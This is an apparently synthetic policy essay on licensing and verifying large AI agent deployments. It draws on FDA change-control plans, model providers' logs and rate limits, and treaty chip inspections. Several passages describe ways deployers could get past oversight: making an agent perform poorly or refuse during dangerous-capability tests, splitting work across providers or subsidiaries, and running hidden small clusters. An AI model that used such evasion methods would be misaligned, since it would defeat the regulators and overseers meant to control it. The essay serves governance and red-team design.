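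Commercial demand pushed the American government to relax its export controls on encryption. An online shop that takes card payments needs encryption that thieves can't break, and encryption that strong also protects spies. Companies want coding agents at least as much, so a broad ban on scaffolds would face similar pressure. But most of them don't need the most powerful scaffolds. A shop that wants its checkout page repaired doesn't need a thousand agents or an overnight search for a better scaffold, so fewer businesses would lobby against a rule aimed at very large deployments than lobbied against the limits on key length.

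The clearest advantage AI controls have over encryption controls is that AI depends on a scarce input. PGP could run on an ordinary home computer, so once someone had a copy, no supplier could take it away. A scaffold does nothing without a model, and a strong model needs expensive chips to run. If the model is available only through hosted access, its owner can refuse service even to someone who has a copy of the scaffold. This difference is the biggest weakness in using encryption to argue that AI controls are bound to fail.

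The advantage is smaller for models with released weights. Their owners can't recall them, and a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft can run a strong one. A user who has the weights and the chips is nearly as independent as a PGP user was in 1996, though they still can't run as many agents as they like. As chips get cheaper and small models improve, more people will be in that position. The encryption precedent is therefore a strong argument against relying on a ban on publishing scaffolds, particularly for released models, but a much weaker one against controlling the strongest hosted models and large clusters.

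## Licensing changes in advance: the medical-device model

Companies change their scaffolds all the time, so a government that licensed large deployments of agents would have to decide which changes needed fresh approval. The regulator could not keep up if it had to approve every new tool, but if it reviewed no changes, the licence would soon describe a system that no longer existed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, and handles it by approving some future changes in advance.

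### The predetermined change control plan

American device law assumes that a device will stay largely the same after the FDA reviews it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer usually has to file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works poorly for AI software, which manufacturers expect to keep retraining. The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

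Under section 515C, as it stands in the U.S. Code, a manufacturer can include a plan of expected changes in its application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. The device must already be safe and effective without the changes, so a manufacturer can't get a poor device approved by promising to improve it.

The FDA described what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current final version under the same title (2025) in August 2025. The guidance is not binding. Both versions divide a plan into three parts, which the 2024 text explains in detail:

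- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should also state how often it will update the device, whether software will apply the updates automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test each change and deliver it to users. It sets the pass marks in advance.
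- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks.

A manufacturer probably needs a new submission to make a significant change that isn't in the plan, or to make a listed change if it skips a step of the protocol or misses a pass mark. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. No plan can allow a change that takes a device outside its intended use. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

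Section 515C also limits gradual drift. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. They must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under a plan.

### One device and its update

Fibresolve is a program that looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, in chest CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. The research team includes staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

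The first version used only the scan. The second adds another image model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on the first version if those details are missing. The plan required the new version to meet the original accuracy targets and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version at either detecting the disease or ruling it out.

The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. The new version detected 37 of the 83 cases of the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188. These gains could be due to chance, but the test only had to show that the update did no serious harm. IMVARIA did not need a new clinical study. However, a company that keeps testing new versions on the same patients may eventually select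 one that just happens to perform well on those patients.

Change plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or about 17%, had one. There appears to be no public running total. One update that the manufacturer helped to assess can't show how well plans work in general. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to adopt such plans, points out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee what changes they will make.

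The EU's AI Act already lets providers make changes they defined in advance without a new assessment. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A scaffold licence would first have to specify this.

### A licence for a telephone company's agents

Suppose a telephone company runs 2,000 copies of a permitted model to diagnose faults in its network. The agents read equipment logs and write repair plans, and engineers carry out the repairs. The regulator has a private suite of 300 dangerous tasks, mostly attacks on computer networks, and sets its red line at a 50% success rate. When an independent laboratory tries hard to bring out the system's abilities, the system scores 12%.

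The regulator could then issue a licence on these terms:

| Part of the licence | Terms |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed without review | New read-only tools, a memory up to ten times as long, and new instructions for the same job |
| Test before each change | The laboratory runs the whole changed system on all 300 tasks |
| Ceiling | A score of 17%, which leaves room for later gains and measurement error |
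| Triggers for fresh review | A score above the ceiling, 20,000 parallel copies, write access to any new system, or a new use |
| Impact assessment | The company's account of how each allowed change could help an attacker, and which tests would reveal it |

A year under the licence might go like this.

1. In March, the company gives the agents a tool that searches security bulletins. The score rises to 14%, so the company reports the result and deploys the tool.
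2. In June, it triples the length of the agents' memory. The score rises to 16%, and the company deploys this change too.
3. In September, it tries a tool that reads the source code of the network equipment. The tool is read-only, but the score rises to 19%, so the company needs a fresh review before using it.
4. In December, it wants the agents to carry out repairs themselves. That requires write access to the network, which triggers a review whatever the score.

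The ceiling applies to the total score because small gains add up. If the licence instead allowed each change to add three points to the previous version's score, thirteen unreviewed changes could take the system from 12% to 51%, past the red line.

The company must also report every test, including the ones it fails. Suppose a changed system's true success rate is 20%. If the tasks are equally hard, the system has about an 11% chance of scoring 17% or less in one run. A company that could test it six times and report only the lowest score would have an even chance of passing.

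The number of copies matters even when no single copy changes. Suppose each agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into a certain system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with 2,000 agents and 86% with 20,000. If only a tenfold increase triggers a review, 18,000 agents would not trigger one, though the chance is already 83%. A tenfold trigger is simple, but it is probably too loose for a task where one success is enough, and a twofold or threefold trigger would be safer.

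Memory complicates the testing because each agent may have different notes after a month of work. A test of a fresh copy would miss anything useful that the working copies have saved, so the laboratory would need to test some copies with memories from the live system. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold poses a similar problem. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic updates. Similarly, the scaffold licence could let software propose changes but require the laboratory to test them before the company deploys them.

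Routine testing need not cost much. Xu paid about $780 to run one scaffold through a set of held-out tasks. At that price, a company that changed and retested its scaffold every week would pay about $40,000 a year. Hiring experts to look for hidden abilities would add a lot to this.

### Where the analogy is weak

A medical device has one manufacturer that answers to the FDA, but an agent may combine one company's model, another's scaffold and tools from several others. The FDA has begun to face this problem with devices built on other companies' models. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency has asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to those models. It is also considering a voluntary file in which a model's developer could give the agency confidential information for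 device makers to refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise any use of the model, and that the device maker would still have to prove safety.

A scaffold licence could work the same way, with the deploying company responsible for the whole system. A halt on training would make that company's job a little easier, since a permitted model's weights should not change. But the company might still lack the access it needs to find out what a hosted model can do.

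An agent's lack of a fixed use is a bigger problem. Fibresolve does one job, so a reviewer can tell whether an update stays within it. The telephone company can promise to use its agents only for network faults, but the model can still write a novel or attack a bank's computers. A test limited to the stated use would miss the abilities that matter most.

The FDA has little experience with such general systems. By June 2026, it had apparently not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. That August, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the parts of a device that the FDA expects may change, including prompts, retrieval, guardrails and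 orchestration logic. All of these are part of the scaffold, and the FDA thinks they can make it harder to confine a product to its intended use.

Change plans are one option in the FDA's discussion paper. Another is to test AI systems' knowledge and reasoning, somewhat as medical boards test doctors, since nobody can test every case the systems may meet. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says the paper's approach would almost certainly require new legislation. Competence tests can show that a system is good enough for a particular job, but a scaffold regulator wants to know whether the system is too capable at some other task.

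The most important difference between the two kinds of licence is the company's incentive during testing. A device maker wants a high score on the FDA's tests, so it has every reason to get the best performance from its product. But a company with a scaffold licence wants a low score on the dangerous tasks, and it can get one by using poor prompts, leaving out a tool or making the agent refuse during the test. The regulator therefore can't rely on the company's own tests, whereas the FDA can largely rely on a device maker's tests on a locked set of patients with known diagnoses.

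Good changes are also harder to separate from bad ones in agents than in medical devices. Better detection of lung disease helps patients and harms nobody, but a tool that helps an agent find the cause of a network fault may also help it find a way to break into the network. The more useful the telephone company makes its agents, the sooner they may reach the ceiling.

Success is also harder to judge for a scaffold than for a medical device. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for about 95% of the Fibresolve patients. The laboratory can check whether a simulated attack worked, but it has no correct answer to compare a weapon plan against. It might use another model to grade such plans. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for AI graders, so a scaffold regulator would have none to copy.

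Finally, the FDA can correct some mistakes after a device goes on sale, because doctors report problems and the manufacturer can withdraw an update. The discussion paper considers greater use of such evidence for generative AI. Relying on it would be reasonable for many of the telephone company's ordinary errors, but a regulator can't wait to see whether a scaffold helps someone make a biological weapon.

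### Licensing only the large deployers

A supporter of licensing could reply that most of these objections apply to scaffolds in general, while a licence would cover only organisations above a certain scale. The telephone company is easy to identify and has a legal department. It can state what its 2,000 agents are for, keep a record of each version and pay for tests. Thousands of hobbyists can't do this, but they wouldn't need a licence because none of them runs agents on that scale.

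Device law already works this way to some extent. The FDA regulates only software that meets the legal definition of a device, and Congress has excluded software for hospital administration and healthy living. The agency also asks for more evidence about riskier devices. People still value its review of cancer tests even though anyone can write a diet app without it.

I find this reply convincing for dangers that grow with scale, such as thousands of agents searching software for flaws at once, but less so where one capable agent is enough to cause harm. The licence would still not cover small groups using released weights.

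Large deployers are still a sensible place to start. They do much of the work that a hundred-line scaffold can't do, and their test results would give a regulator early warning of what smaller groups may be able to do later.

### What a pilot would have to show

A regulator could test the licence with about ten volunteer companies for a year. It should first count how many of their changes fit the licence. If most needed a fresh review, the licence would save little time, and if nearly all fitted, its terms might be too broad. Two officials should also independently judge whether each change fits, because frequent disagreement would mean companies could not predict what the licence allowed.

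The pilot would also have to check whether the regular test suite catches dangerous changes. Independent researchers could build 60 changes that look routine but raise a system's score above the ceiling on a second, secret set of dangerous tasks. If the regular suite caught all 60, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the suite misses fewer than 5% of changes like these. The researchers should include small changes that are dangerous only in combination. They should also submit harmless changes, because companies would have a reason to avoid the scheme if the suite blocked many of those.

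The companies that volunteer are probably the ones most willing to comply, so the pilot would also need a group with a reason to cheat. The regulator could pay a team for each point it takes off a system's test score without reducing what the system can do. If the team often succeeded, a low score from a licensed company would be weak evidence that its system had limited capabilities.

Comparing companies inside and outside the pilot would be a better test of the licence than a year without a serious incident, because such incidents should be rare anyway. If scaffolds from companies outside the pilot crossed the ceiling much more often on the same tests, the licence would have changed what companies deploy. The regulator should also watch for companies that split one deployment among several subsidiaries to stay below the licensing threshold.

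## What hosts and inspectors can see

A regulator that licenses large agent deployments also has to find the undeclared ones. If the agents use a hosted model, the company that runs the model can look for them in its records. If they use released weights on their owner's chips, someone has to find the chips and then work out what the chips are being used for.

### What a provider can see

Suppose a customer's agent searches a company's software for security flaws. The scaffold runs on the customer's computer and sends a request to a hosted model in each round. Each request includes the record of the work so far, so the model's provider can read much of what the agent has done, but only what the scaffold sends.

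Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to find out what such companies record and control. The table applies the findings to the customer's agent.

| Part of the work | What the provider can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The account, its billing and sometimes identity documents | Whether the same person has accounts elsewhere |
| Calls to the model | Tokens read and written, including hidden reasoning, and the region that served the request | Calls to other companies' models |
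| Tools the provider runs, such as web search | Each request and its result | What the customer later does with the result |
| Tools on the customer's machine | The request the model wrote, and any result the scaffold sends back | What the tool actually did |
| The scaffold | The instructions and records it sends | The code that divides the work, checks answers and picks the best |

How much a provider sees depends partly on its products. OpenAI offers its own isolated environment where agents can run code. Anthropic's tools for typing commands and editing files only define the format of a request, which the customer's machine carries out.

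A customer can hide a project by dividing it between AI companies. One company's model could review half of the software and another's the other half, while a program on the customer's computer merges the reports. Each company would see an ordinary code review. To catch this, the companies would have to pool records about their customers, and many customers would object.

The records also don't last long. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for some of the most capable Claude models it hosts. An investigator would therefore struggle to reconstruct a year-long project.

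### What a provider can do about it

Providers have strong control over the customers they can see. They can filter a model's outputs, refuse certain tools, slow a customer down, suspend an account or retire a model. Rate limits come closest to restricting the size of a group of agents. Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its highest numbered tier. If each agent makes six requests a minute, the limits allow about 8 agents in the lowest tier and 670 in the highest, although separate token limits may allow fewer. A provider can change these limits without changing the model or the chips it runs on.

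Ansari sorts his twenty mechanisms by function. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven enforce limits. Fifteen of the mechanisms, including usage records, account checks and rate limits, already have a commercial foundation. Of the other five, two could be ready in two or three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

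Three of the five unfinished mechanisms would help an outsider check a provider's claims. One is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Researchers can generate such proofs for small models, but doing so for a leading model would take far too much extra computation. For now, a government mostly has to trust what the provider reports or send its own auditors.

Ansari also rated each mechanism against people with different resources and roles.

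| Who is trying to evade the controls | Mechanisms rated adequate (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
| A user with moderate resources | 6 |
| A user with the resources of a state | 3 |
| A state running the model itself | 0 |

Against a state that runs its own models, he rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective. He includes rate limiting among the three because, he argues, the state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That rating seems generous, since an intelligence service with 5,000 agents and its own data centre does not need to sell anything.

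### How long hosting keeps control

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up all of these controls over anyone who runs the model independently. It can't count their tokens, slow them down or switch the model off.

Many people who use open models still rent them from a host because the largest ones need a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 64 of them would cost about $2 million.

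Companies that host open models can see accounts and tokens, just as OpenAI can. But a customer who loses access at one host can go to another, perhaps in a different country, and an organisation with enough chips doesn't need a host. Legal duties for hosts would therefore cover most users of the largest open models, but not the states and well-funded groups that worry governments most.

Hosting also lets a company control an ability only until someone releases another model that has it. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of overall capability, up from its earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that leading Chinese open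 models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The gap between open and closed models varies by model and by ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached on cyber tasks six or seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, in which case an average of four months could be nearer eight.

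These are short periods for a government. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber attacks in September 2026. If the gap of six or seven months holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar skills in March or April 2027. Open models can also be useful before they catch up completely. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue.

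Under a worldwide halt on training, the strongest hosted models could stay under their owners' control for years if nobody leaked or stole the weights. Open models could then catch up only through better scaffolds, which might take a long time. Epoch AI compares the average gap between open and hosted models to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the best scaffold listed for GPT-5 closed only about 30% of the gap between the two models' scores with a basic scaffold. This is only one benchmark, and better scaffolds for GPT-5 may be possible, but the result suggests that hosting would give much more lasting control during a halt than it does now.

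### Inspecting another country's chips

Rival states can't rely on each other's companies to report honestly, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor the chips directly. Within 120 days of their proposed treaty taking effect, each country would have to place every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit in a declared facility. Each country would also update its register of these chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors could stay on site, install cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. If they couldn't verify that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off.

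Operators might also have to declare what each chip has been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check. Suppose an operator spends 1% of its chips' time on training and declares it as something else. If inspectors choose 300 periods at random and rerun the declared work for each, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one period that was falsely declared.

The connections between chips offer a simpler way to tell training from running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* proposes dividing a data centre into "pods", with fast connections between chips in the same pod but only slow links between pods. Inspectors can check the cables and switches without seeing the model, its data or its code.

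This works because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates about the same size as the model. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 140 gigabytes. A normal data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second carries that in about three seconds, while the proposal's link of 1 megabit per second would take 13 days. Developers have ways to exchange less data, so the proposal aims only to make large training runs take about 100 times as long.

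MIRI's thresholds are so low that this might not be enough. The proposal suggests that pods of around a hundred chips may be small enough, since developers usually train large models on thousands. But at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hundred H100s in one pod would reach their prohibition level of 10^24 FLOP in about four months without using the slow link. Inspectors would need smaller pods or additional checks.

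The slow link would barely hinder a group of agents. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, which is about what 600 agents would write at 50 tokens a second each. If each pod can hold the whole model, an orchestrator can spread its agents over many pods and let them exchange reports freely. Ord similarly notes that developers can spread inference across sites much more easily than training.

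### What the running is for

Evidence that a data centre is only running models doesn't show what the models are being used for. An agent that repairs an online shop's website and an agent that looks for a better way to train AI both read code, write code and run tests. Their power use and network traffic would look much the same. Rerunning the declared work would not distinguish them, because both operators could truthfully declare that they were running a permitted model.

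Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors could verify that nobody is creating a new AI much more easily than they could verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They thought the harder task was manageable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing such research substantially. By late 2026 this view was harder to defend, because OpenAI's chief scientist had reported that AI was already contributing meaningfully to the design of the company's newest models.

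Inspectors would have to read what the agents write, or have software read it, to find out what the agents are doing. AI companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this screening is. AI research would be harder to detect because most of it looks like ordinary programming.

Suppose a country's data centres handle a million agent runs a day, and ten of them are forbidden research. A screening program that catches 90% of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 false alarms. Inspectors would have to look through all of this innocent customers' work every day, including trade secrets of another country's companies. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would cut the false alarms to about 100 a day, but the program would have to distinguish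 AI research from other programming extremely well.

### What sixteen chips can run

Clusters of up to sixteen H100s would stay outside the inspection system, so their owners could run any scaffold without anyone watching. DeepSeek-V3 is a suitable model for working out how many agents that allows. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so a token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. The treaty's definition gives an H100 a speed of 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and it is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. At a tenth of the 8-bit peak, sixteen chips would produce

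16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.1 / (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 43,000 tokens per second

At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough for more than 800 agents. With 16-bit numbers it would be about half as many.

Memory might reduce this number further. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1,280 gigabytes, and the model takes up 671 of them at one byte per weight. The remaining 609 gigabytes would give each of 800 agents about three quarters of a gigabyte for its record, so agents with long records would probably have to take turns. Agents also read far more than they write, and reading uses computation too. A more cautious estimate is therefore a few hundred agents at once. The actual speed could be higher or lower than the assumed tenth of peak, and a government could check this by renting sixteen H100s and running real agents on them for a day.

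Memory also limits which models such a cluster can run. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, too much for sixteen H100s, even though its developer already stores most of the weights in a compressed 4-bit format. Another common set-up needs at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Those would probably exceed the treaty's limit too, since each is more than twice as fast as an H100. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. The unmonitored clusters could therefore run strong models from 2025 and some smaller ones from 2026, but not the largest open models.

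Several such clusters could still work together. Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if their owners network them "to perform workloads together", so five groups of sixteen that shared a project would break the rule. But they would exchange only text, so inspectors would have little to notice. Inspectors may also miss somewhat larger clusters. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the speed in the example, 100 hidden H100s could run about 5,000 agents.

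### Watching the people instead

Inspectors could also monitor people who might do forbidden research. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who have worked on restricted subjects, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could report anonymously and receive asylum. If the United States and China both agreed, inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in each country.

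These methods suit a small profession. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, and that a few hundred are critical to it. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments have managed groups of specialists before. From 1994, for example, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they would not sell their skills.

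Nobody seems to have counted the people who can build an agent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 47 million professional software developers in 2025, which includes many who could not build a very good scaffold and omits some hobbyists who could. If even one in a hundred of those developers could build one, that would be 470,000 people, more than ninety times the technical staff of the leading AI companies. Officials could not interview them all, and twenty inspections a year would reach almost none of them.

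Training research also leaves evidence that scaffold research doesn't leave. A researcher with a new training method eventually has to try it on a large model, and inspectors check that monitored training runs use only approved techniques. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. The inventor of a scaffold can test it by running a permitted model, and the draft has no list of approved techniques for the code around that model.

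### Catching only the large projects

Verification might still work even if it caught only large projects. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a project with many researchers and chips, but accept that it might miss a few people with ordinary hardware. That risk is reasonable for training, because they estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A project small enough to stay hidden would therefore be very slow, unless someone had found a much more efficient way to train.

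The same reasoning applies fairly well to large deployments of agents. At the speed in the example, 10,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each would need nearly 200 H100s. Their owner would have to use a provider, which could see the traffic, or a cluster far above the limit, which inspectors would have a chance of finding. The provider or inspectors would still have to work out what the agents were for.

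Inventing a scaffold takes much less compute. Each of Xu's automated searches processed about 200 million tokens, which sixteen H100s could process in under an hour and a half at 40,000 tokens a second together. Even at a tenth of that speed, a handful of people could run several hundred searches in a year and share the best result with anyone. But they would have to use a weaker model than the one in Xu's successful searches, and when Xu tried a weaker model, the search made the agent worse. Small groups may therefore find it hard to improve scaffolds even with enough compute to run the searches.

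Catching only the large projects is enough if a small number of agents can't do catastrophic harm. A government could test this before relying on it by giving five engineers sixteen H100s, the best open model that fits on them, and six months in a secure laboratory to build a system that crosses a red line. If several teams failed by a wide margin, inspectors could reasonably concentrate on large clusters and repeat the test whenever a better scaffold appeared.

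Researchers also need to test what inspectors can detect. They could hide forbidden AI research among ordinary coding work in a monitored data centre and ask three teams to find it. One team would get only power and network readings, the second would also get token counts and tool requests, and the third would get the full text. If only the third team succeeded, states could enforce a rule on scaffolds only by letting foreign inspectors read their companies' work.
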